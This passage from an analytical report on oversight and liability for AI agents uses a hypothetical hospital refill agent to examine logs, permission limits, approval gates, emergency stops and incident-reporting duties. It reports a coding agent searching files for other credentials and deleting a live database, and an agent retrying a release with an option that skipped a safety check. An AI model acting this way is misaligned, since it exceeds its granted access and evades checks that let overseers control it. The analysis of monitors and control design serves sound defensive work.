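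Suppose the hospital keeps a perfect log but never examines it. In the five months before the poisoning, the agent sent 14 daily methotrexate orders for patients with arthritis. Pharmacists happened to notice 11 and changed them by hand, and three patients realised the label was wrong. Nobody connected these cases. The poisoned patient's lawyer can show the jury all 14, with dates and times, and argue that the hospital should have known about them because a weekly search for daily methotrexate orders would have taken a few minutes. Without the log, the hospital could have argued more plausibly that these were isolated mistakes and that it had no practical way to connect them.

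After hackers stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, banks that had issued the cards sued the company for negligence. They alleged that Target had disabled some security features and failed to act on warning signs as the attack began. In 2014 a federal court in Minnesota refused to dismiss the claim, because those failures, if proved, could have caused the banks foreseeable harm. A hospital that leaves 14 wrong orders unexamined in its log would be open to similar criticism.

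This may tempt companies to record as little as possible to avoid blame, which is risky. Besides the AI Act's requirements, US rules under HIPAA, the health privacy law, require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data and to review those records regularly. The HIPAA rules are mainly about security, so a hospital could carefully check who had opened each file and still miss every dosing error. But a hospital whose staff already review logs would find it harder to argue that a weekly search for dangerous orders was too much trouble.

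A careful hospital also needs the log to defend itself. If a pharmacist had checked the methotrexate order against the other clinic's record, the log might be the only proof. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear industry research, including interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that a company can significantly reduce its exposure to liability by keeping thorough records of how it manages its risks. They also describe how Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge alongside formal compliance. The hospital should therefore record its reviews as well as the agent's decisions, noting who looked at the weekly figures, what they found and what they did about it.

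## Permission limits: what the system may do without a person's approval

According to its log, the refill agent could order up to 28 days' supply of a drug without approval, and the order that poisoned the methotrexate patient was for exactly 28 days. The hospital set the limit in days, but the danger depended on the total dose. A 28-day supply is 40 mg for a patient taking 10 mg once a week, but 280 mg for one taking 10 mg every morning. Doctors seldom prescribe more than 25 mg a week for rheumatoid arthritis, or 100 mg over 28 days. If the dispensing system had held every order above that amount until a pharmacist approved it, the agent would still have misread the "M", but the tablets would probably have stayed in the pharmacy.

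A permission limit is a technical restriction on the data, tools, amounts or actions open to a system. It can cap the harm from outputs that nobody predicted. Suppose the dispensing system accepts at most q milligrams per order and r orders an hour, and staff need t hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The most the agent can wrongly order is then

q × r × t

The cap depends only on the staff's reaction time and on ordinary code, which engineers can test. It is the same whether the agent fails once a year or on every request, because this expression does not include the probability of an error. In Hand's formula, testing and retraining reduce the probability of harm, P, while a permission limit reduces its size, L. Limits are therefore most useful when P is hard to estimate, for example just after an update.

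### Limits for the refill agent

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program should run with only the privileges it needs for its job. The other limits in the table apply the same idea to logins, amounts and time.

| Limit | Setting for the refill agent | What it prevents |
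|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Can read medicines, allergies and test results, but has no access to email or psychiatric notes | Sending a diagnosis to an employer |
| Separate credentials | Has its own login, which works only for refills | Using a pharmacist's wider powers |
| Read-only default | Can read the patient's record but not change it | Turning a misreading into a "fact" that the next doctor relies on |
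| Amount limit | 100 mg of methotrexate per patient in 28 days | The daily dose |
| Rate limit | 60 methotrexate orders a day, when 40 is usual | A fault that reaches every patient on the drug |
| Approval gate | A pharmacist must agree before the agent exceeds either limit | Large orders that nobody has considered |
| Delay before irreversible steps | The pharmacy holds orders for dangerous drugs for 24 hours | Harm from errors that staff find within a day |

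A credential is a string of characters, such as a password or token, that a program presents to show what it may do. If the agent borrowed a pharmacist's login, the dispensing system would apply the pharmacist's limits to the agent, and the log would record the agent's actions under the pharmacist's name. The hospital also could not cut off the agent's access without locking out the pharmacist.

The amount limit has to count everything a patient receives in the period. Otherwise, an agent whose 280 mg order was refused might send three smaller ones. The rate limit has to apply to each drug separately, because the agent sends about 33,000 orders a day and a fault affecting one drug would hardly change the total.

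Staff can cancel an order but cannot take back a tablet the patient has swallowed, so the best time for a delay is before the patient collects the medicine. Most people ask for a refill a few days early, so a 24-hour hold is a minor inconvenience for them, and a pharmacist could release the order at once for someone who has run out. But the hold helps only if somebody looks for errors while it lasts, for example by searching each day for orders that tell patients to take methotrexate daily.

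These limits do not catch every error. The agent could still order 25 mg a week for a patient who should take 10 mg, or a normal dose of the wrong drug.

Least privilege is also harder to apply to an agent whose job is less clearly defined. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply it to an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, since the combination may reveal more than any one source. A partial answer is to grant permissions for a single task and let them expire. But a coding agent may need to delete files on one task and must never do so on the next, so someone still has to decide which tasks allow deletion.

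### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when its credentials did not match. It looked for other credentials and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and in nine seconds this deleted the storage volume that held the live data.

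The backups also seemed to be gone. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies confirmed the recovery.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had access to the whole account. He conceded that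 the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Railway did offer narrower tokens, so Crane was wrong about environments. But Crane needed a token that could only manage domains, and Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token with that limit.

| Limit | Who could have set it | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
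|---|---|---|
| Keeping the token where the agent could not read it | PocketOS | Yes, unless the agent found another |
| A token that could only manage domains | Railway, by offering one | Yes |
| A token for one project or environment | PocketOS, from Railway's existing options | Only if the live volume was outside that project or environment |
| Confirmation through a channel the agent could not use | Railway | Yes, if the person read the request |
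| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Railway | No, but PocketOS could have undone it |

The hardest omission to defend is Railway's failure to delay deletions ordered by software, which took effect at once. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, and it extended that delay to software commands within days of the incident. Adding the delay was therefore a small burden, and it would have worked whatever had gone wrong with the token, the model or the instructions. PocketOS could have protected itself by keeping recent backups with another company.

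Written instructions did not stop the agent. Crane says the project's rules and Cursor's own prohibited destructive steps that nobody had requested, and he concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". He is right, because an instruction only makes an action less likely, whereas a token without permission to delete makes it impossible with that token. Crane also published a text in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. He calls it a confession, but it needs the same caution as the written reasoning in an agent's log.

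Anthropic, at least, could have foreseen this kind of error. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. It also says that the system card for Opus 4.6, the report on the model's behaviour and risks, documented such excessive initiative. Although nobody could have predicted this agent's search for this token, a company that leaves powerful tokens in files an agent can read is exposed to a known danger.

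### An older duty to cap automated decisions

For more than a decade, American stockbrokers have had a legal duty to limit automated orders. By 2010, trading programs were sending orders to exchanges in milliseconds, and some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identity without checking the orders first. The SEC, the federal market regulator, explained its new Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which cites an estimate that this "naked" access made up 38% of US stock trading. The document also gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

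*§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also catch apparent mistakes, such as duplicate orders and orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits, either individually or over a short period. The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may pass some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it must keep control of the financial limits and remains responsible for the whole system. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

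The rule does not apply to hospitals, but much of its design would suit one. The broker's software blocks an excessive order before it takes effect, without anyone having to find out why the trading program misfired. The company responsible for the orders also manages the controls. This is a reason for the hospital to enforce the refill agent's 100 mg limit in its own dispensing system, because a careless update could remove a limit kept on the developer's servers. A patient's lawyer could cite the rule to show that capping automated decisions is practical, though a court would not treat the rule as the medical standard of care.

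Other parts are harder to apply outside trading. Dollars can be added together, so one threshold can cover every share a broker trades, but a hospital needs a separate limit for each drug. For an agent that writes emails, there may be no useful quantity to limit, since one short message can disclose a diagnosis. Exchanges can also cancel erroneous trades, whereas a hospital cannot take back a dose that has poisoned a patient. In January 2010, exchanges cancelled trades after mistaken orders cut the price of Rambus shares by about 35%.

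A learned agent may also try to get around a refusal. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. A conventional trading program does only what its programmer wrote when an exchange rejects an order, but a gap in the controls can still be ruinous, as it was for the broker Knight Capital in 2012. Engineers have to assume that a learned agent may find gaps they did not know about.

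### Who makes limits possible and who sets them

EU law divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer (the "provider") and the operator (the "deployer"). Article 14 of the AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so an agent that sends orders by itself needs more oversight than a program that only suggests them.

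Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Human oversight also does not replace the Act's other safeguards. For example, a provider could not leave out a simple dose limit on the ground that a pharmacist would be watching. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met requirements such as those on risk management, accuracy and robustness.

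Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties as a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

For the refill agent, the developer should therefore provide a separate login, a stop control and a setting for the maximum dose per patient. The hospital should choose the maximum and decide who may raise it. If the developer offers a limit only in days, it makes the hospital's job harder. If the hospital raises the maximum to 1,000 mg because staff are tired of interruptions, the hospital is responsible for that decision. The developer should also supply cautious defaults, because its tests show which errors are dangerous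 and many customers will never change the settings. Railway's token is an example of the danger when the easiest choice is also the most powerful.

Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents. MDDI's statement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), announced a framework that recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. Mondaq's *Singapore's Framework for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the framework calls for least-privilege access and for human approval at significant checkpoints or before sensitive actions, and suggests that approval requests include some context and be easy to digest. The government updated the framework on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version includes case studies on agents supplied by other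 companies and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Article 14 does not mention least privilege, so an engineer would learn more from Singapore's framework. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A hospital in Singapore could therefore follow the framework and still be liable for its agent's actions.

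American work on standards is at an earlier stage. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports. Booth and colleagues published their draft the same month to plan a demonstration project. They propose giving agents identities that software can distinguish from human ones, and linking each agent to the person it acts for. They would build on standards such as OAuth, which lets someone grant a program limited access without sharing a password. The project's first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

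The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), still had a call for comments and a summary of earlier ones, but no finished guide. An American court therefore cannot consult a settled federal standard for agents' permissions. It could still ask why a company ignored least privilege, which engineers have known about for 50 years.

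### How often people approve whatever they see

An approval gate requires a system to wait for a person's consent before acting. The best evidence on how people use such gates comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and later reported 97%. The later figure appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why an automated check would replace most of the requests.

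A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic therefore had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

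The automated check, itself a language model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone. If the two had made mistakes independently, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The lower number suggests that the commands the check missed were also hard for people to recognise.

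The testers were working on an unfamiliar project with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was defending a change to its own product. Studies of medical software have found a similar weakness, although a pharmacist who knows the drugs should do better than the testers. In *Automation bias* (2014), Kate Goddard and colleagues gave 26 British family doctors 20 invented prescribing cases each. The doctors chose a prescription, then saw simulated computer advice and could change their answer. After seeing the advice, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. David Lyell and colleagues, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), found that medical students missed more prescribing errors when their software wrongly gave no warning than when they had no such software.

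Article 14 requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy if the overseer has hundreds of requests to get through.

Claude Code's users pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Some of those refusals must be about taste or efficiency rather than danger, but people plainly do read plans. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* warns that a company that asks for consent to every action has built "a pop-up farm", and it advises reserving human approval for rare steps with serious consequences. The attention users give to plans supports that advice.

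The automated check is a learned system that will sometimes let a dangerous action through, so it does not cap harm either. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the refill agent, a model could select which orders a pharmacist sees, but ordinary code should still enforce the 100 mg limit.

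### When a gate is real care

An approval step that nobody can carry out properly may protect the company more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened.

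The hospital's plan to have pharmacists check the riskiest 20,000 decisions a month could go wrong in this way. If the hospital gives the job to one full-time pharmacist, she has about 29 seconds for each order, including the time to open another clinic's record. When she approves a lethal dose, the log will show her name and the time of her click, but a jury should also ask who assigned her that many orders.

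The check is worth its $120,000 a month only if pharmacists catch about a quarter of the dangerous errors. If they caught 13.6%, as the testers did, they would prevent only $68,000 of harm a month. Hand's formula would then not require this form of check, but it might well require a better one, or an amount limit instead.

The hospital can measure its pharmacists' performance much as Anthropic measured its testers'. It could mix 100 deliberately wrong orders into each month's 20,000, with software that cancels any that a pharmacist approves. If the pharmacists catch 90, their true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. The planted errors would also help keep pharmacists alert, because dangerous orders would rise from about one in 250 to about one in 110. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that Singapore's framework suggests measuring how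 often people override the system. That rate is easier to collect but harder to interpret, since a low rate may mean either that the agent is accurate or that reviewers aren't paying attention.

The wording of the approval request also matters. A screen that reads "Methotrexate 10 mg every morning. Approve?" presents the agent's mistake as a finished decision. A better screen would show the original entry, "10 mg M", and ask the pharmacist to enter the schedule before seeing the agent's version. If the two differ, the software should send the order to a second pharmacist. If it asked the first to reconsider, they might give up a correct answer, as some of Goddard's doctors did after seeing bad advice.

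The pharmacist must also be free to refuse. Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, and she has little if her manager reprimands her for every delayed refill.

A developer that relies on human approval as a safeguard has to consider how its customers will use it. The developer would have a weak argument that the pharmacist's approval, rather than its own error, caused the poisoning if it designed a system that sends her hundreds of requests a day and knew from published figures that people approve nearly all such requests. Careless approval is then one of the events the developer should have guarded against.

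## Emergency response: stopping, repairing and reporting bad decisions

Some wrong orders will get past both the permission limits and the pharmacists. How many patients they reach depends on how fast the hospital reacts. It has to detect the fault, decide what to do, stop the agent, switch to a safe fallback, undo the wrong orders, notify the people affected and the authorities, and correct the cause.

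### How harm grows while nobody acts

A simple model covers the first three stages. If a fault causes r wrong decisions an hour, the total before the system stops is

r × (hours to detect + hours to decide + hours to stop)

The refill agent makes a million decisions a month, or about 1,370 an hour. Suppose an update makes 1% of them wrong. If staff stop the agent within an hour, they have up to about 14 wrong decisions to deal with. If the fault begins at six on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, until six on Monday morning, they have about 820, even if the stop button works in one second.

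Patients also keep taking the wrong tablets after the agent stops, until somebody reaches them. Let T be the hours before the stop and u the further hours needed to contact everyone. If patients start taking the tablets at once, each is exposed for T/2 + u hours on average, and the total exposure in patient-hours is

r × T × (T/2 + u)

If u is 24 hours, stopping after one hour results in about 340 patient-hours of exposure, and stopping after 60 hours results in about 44,000. The longer delay increases the number of wrong refills 60-fold and the exposure about 130-fold.

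The hospital could look for faults by having pharmacists check ten random decisions an hour. With 1% of refills wrong, they would find the first error after about ten hours on average. Counting the refills that differ in dose or schedule from the patient's previous one can be faster. Suppose 2% normally differ, usually because a doctor changed the prescription. That makes about 110 every four hours, with a standard deviation of about 10. If every wrong refill changes the dose or schedule, the fault adds about 55. An alarm set at 150 would probably go off within a few hours and would rarely go off by chance. It would miss a fault confined to methotrexate, so the hospital would still need its separate search for daily orders of that drug.

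An alarm is useful only if it reaches somebody who will act on it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. Programmers had written the software's rules by hand, rather than having it learn them from data, and the faulty part followed those rules exactly. The case is still useful here because the company failed at almost every stage of the response, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes those failures in detail.

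Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the function. When orders carrying the flag reached the missed server, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.

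From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system gave early warning of the problem in 97 emails to staff, which mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, at a cost of about $10 million a minute.

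Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up when the market opened. It was in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

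Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. According to the SEC's order, either a second person checking the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the event. The SEC also faulted Knight for not telling its technicians when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

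### Deciding and stopping

Knight's engineers tried to understand the problem before stopping it. This instinct is natural but usually wrong, because the harm grows during the diagnosis. With a learned system, diagnosis may take weeks or never succeed.

The hospital can work out beforehand how sure its staff should be of a fault before they stop the agent. Suppose the fallback costs $7,000 an hour in extra work and delayed medicines, and each wrong refill causes an average of $5,000 in harm, the figure used earlier for dangerous errors. A fault that makes 1% of decisions wrong then causes about $68,500 of harm an hour, so stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds about 10%. Most stops ordered near that threshold would prove unnecessary, so managers should not punish the pharmacists who order them.

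That pharmacist also needs the authority to act alone at three in the morning. A rule such as "if the count passes 150, switch the agent off and then call the manager" reduces the time spent deciding to almost nothing.

The hospital should be able to stop the agent without relying on it to follow a stop instruction. It can disable the agent's login in the dispensing system, which blocks new orders even if the agent keeps sending them. Staff also have to freeze orders already in the queue and stop any scheduled tasks or sub-agents that work under other logins. They should practise this, because an untested procedure may miss a queued order, a scheduled task or a sub-agent.

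### When stopping does harm

A hospital that switches off its refill agent still receives 1,370 requests an hour. Some come from people with epilepsy or heart failure who are about to run out of medicine. At five minutes a request, the hospital would need about 114 pharmacists working at once to replace the agent, and it does not have them.

The hospital might have enough pharmacists for the urgent cases. If 5% of patients will run out within a day, that is about 69 requests an hour, which six pharmacists can handle. The others can wait, but about 31,000 of them will have built up after 24 hours. The hospital needs a plan for those, such as using the older rule-based software to issue a week's supply of low-risk medicines at the patient's previous dose.

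A fallback like this needs testing on an ordinary working day. The hospital could switch the agent off for two hours, measure how long urgent patients wait, and check whether the pharmacists can still log in to the old software. The test should include cases the agent has misjudged, because those are when the hospital will need the fallback.

A crash involving the driverless-car company Cruise shows why. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after such an impact. It dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

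Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car standing in a traffic lane is a hazard. But the car chose this fallback using the same software that had just assessed the crash incorrectly. A safer design would have kept the car still unless it could establish that nobody was underneath. The equivalent mistake with the refill agent would be to let it decide which patients are urgent after staff have switched it off for misreading records.

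Cruise also failed to give the authorities a full account of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff who already knew about the dragging met regulators the day after the crash and did not mention it. They had meant to show it by playing a video, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

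The false report was a separate failure from the manoeuvre. It did not add to the woman's injuries, and it would have been inexcusable even if the manoeuvre had been perfect.

### Undoing the damage and correcting the cause

Once the agent has stopped, staff can use the log to list every order that the faulty version sent. They should review all of them, because patients who have not complained may not have noticed the error. Orders still in the pharmacy are easy to cancel. With the 24-hour hold on dangerous drugs described earlier, a hospital that detects the fault in four hours can catch every order for those drugs before it leaves. If detection takes 60 hours, the orders from the first 36 hours will already have gone out.

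Staff then have to telephone the patients who have the tablets, starting with those whose drugs can kill. Speed matters even for someone who has already taken too much, since doctors can treat methotrexate poisoning with folinic acid, which works best when given early.

Correcting the cause of an error includes checking whether it could produce errors elsewhere. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. A hospital would make the same mistake if it changed "M" to "Monday" in one patient's record and left every other ambiguous abbreviation alone.

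After a repair, the developer should rerun its tests and return the agent to service in stages, as it did at the first release.

### Legal duties and deadlines

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data about a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system as the instructions describe. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If a provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate, and to tell deployers. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must immediately investigate and inform the authorities.

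The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Because "indirectly" is enough, a provider would have to report a poisoning even if a pharmacist had approved the order. The European Commission's draft guidance includes misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime among its examples of malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A provider might therefore also have to report a seizure caused by a failed fallback.

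If the refill agent counts as a medical device, the developer reports deaths and injuries under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

Other rules apply to the companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. In the EU, their voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents", such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and the act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

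| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days after becoming aware of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturer | 15 days; 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious public health threat |
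| EU code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturer | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| US medical device rules | Hospital | 10 working days, for deaths and serious injuries |
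| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

The refill agent's developer is almost certainly too small to be covered by the two state laws, though the company that supplies the agent's underlying model may be large enough. Even for that company, an ordinary dosing error would probably not count as a loss of control.

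The 15 days in Article 73 are an outer limit, since the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the developer has a reason to require prompt notice in its contracts with hospitals. A provider that does not yet know everything may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Cruise's staff, by contrast, already knew the fact they left out. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Disabling the agent's login and keeping the faulty version intact would satisfy this rule without leaving patients at risk.

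These deadlines do not cover how quickly to stop the system. In 15 days, a fault affecting 1% of refills would produce about 4,900 wrong orders. A company could file its report on time and still be negligent because it let the agent keep running.

The starting dates are less clear than the periods. The 2026 amendments postponed Articles 20 and 26, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027 and August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, whose original starting date was 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed. The more natural reading is that providers have nothing to report under Article 73 until the classification rules take effect.

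### Duties after sale

American negligence law can require a manufacturer to act on dangers it discovers after selling a product. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors had learned that the power brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair the cars when owners brought them in but did not warn the owners. One owner's brakes failed, and he took the car to a dealer. A mechanic who knew about the fault forgot it and drove the car into a colleague, crushing his leg. Michigan's highest court held that General Motors had a duty to warn promptly, and that the mechanic's forgetfulness did not necessarily relieve the company of liability.

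Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a seller must warn of a danger after sale if four conditions are met. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people who need the warning and to assume that they don't know of the danger. Those people must be able to receive the warning and act on it. Finally, the risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

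The refill agent's developer has a contract with every hospital that uses the agent and can reach them all within an hour, whereas a car maker in the 1950s might have lost track of who owned its cars after a few resales. If one hospital reported that the agent misreads "M", the developer would have little excuse for not telling the others that day.

A duty to recall is narrower. The Restatement generally limits it to sellers that a government has ordered to recall a product, and to those that begin a recall voluntarily and then carry it out carelessly. California goes further and lets juries decide whether a reasonable manufacturer would have recalled or repaired the product. The usual argument against a general duty, that finding and repairing thousands of machines is expensive, is much weaker when the developer runs the software on its own servers and can switch off a faulty version for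 every customer at once.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the cause was the lack of a safety update within the manufacturer's control.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A central question in the lawsuits against OpenAI is what a company must do when its own software detects danger. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had talked to ChatGPT for months. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. The software allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The rate allegedly rose from two or three flagged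 messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have ended dangerous ones, directed users to other help or flagged messages for human review. They point out that ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted books. They also allege that the software recognised injuries in photographs their son uploaded, yet gave his final image a self-harm score of 0%. If these allegations are right, the rising number of flags over four months was a much better indication of risk than the last score. A system that judged each message separately would have missed that pattern, just as a hospital could miss the pattern in 14 wrong methotrexate orders by treating each as an isolated mistake.

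OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing, it argued that ChatGPT did not cause the teenager's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said in the filing that he had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

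In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 such cases, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December. They were still under way. OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect the company from strict product liability but not from negligence claims.

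### Whether an alert creates a duty to act

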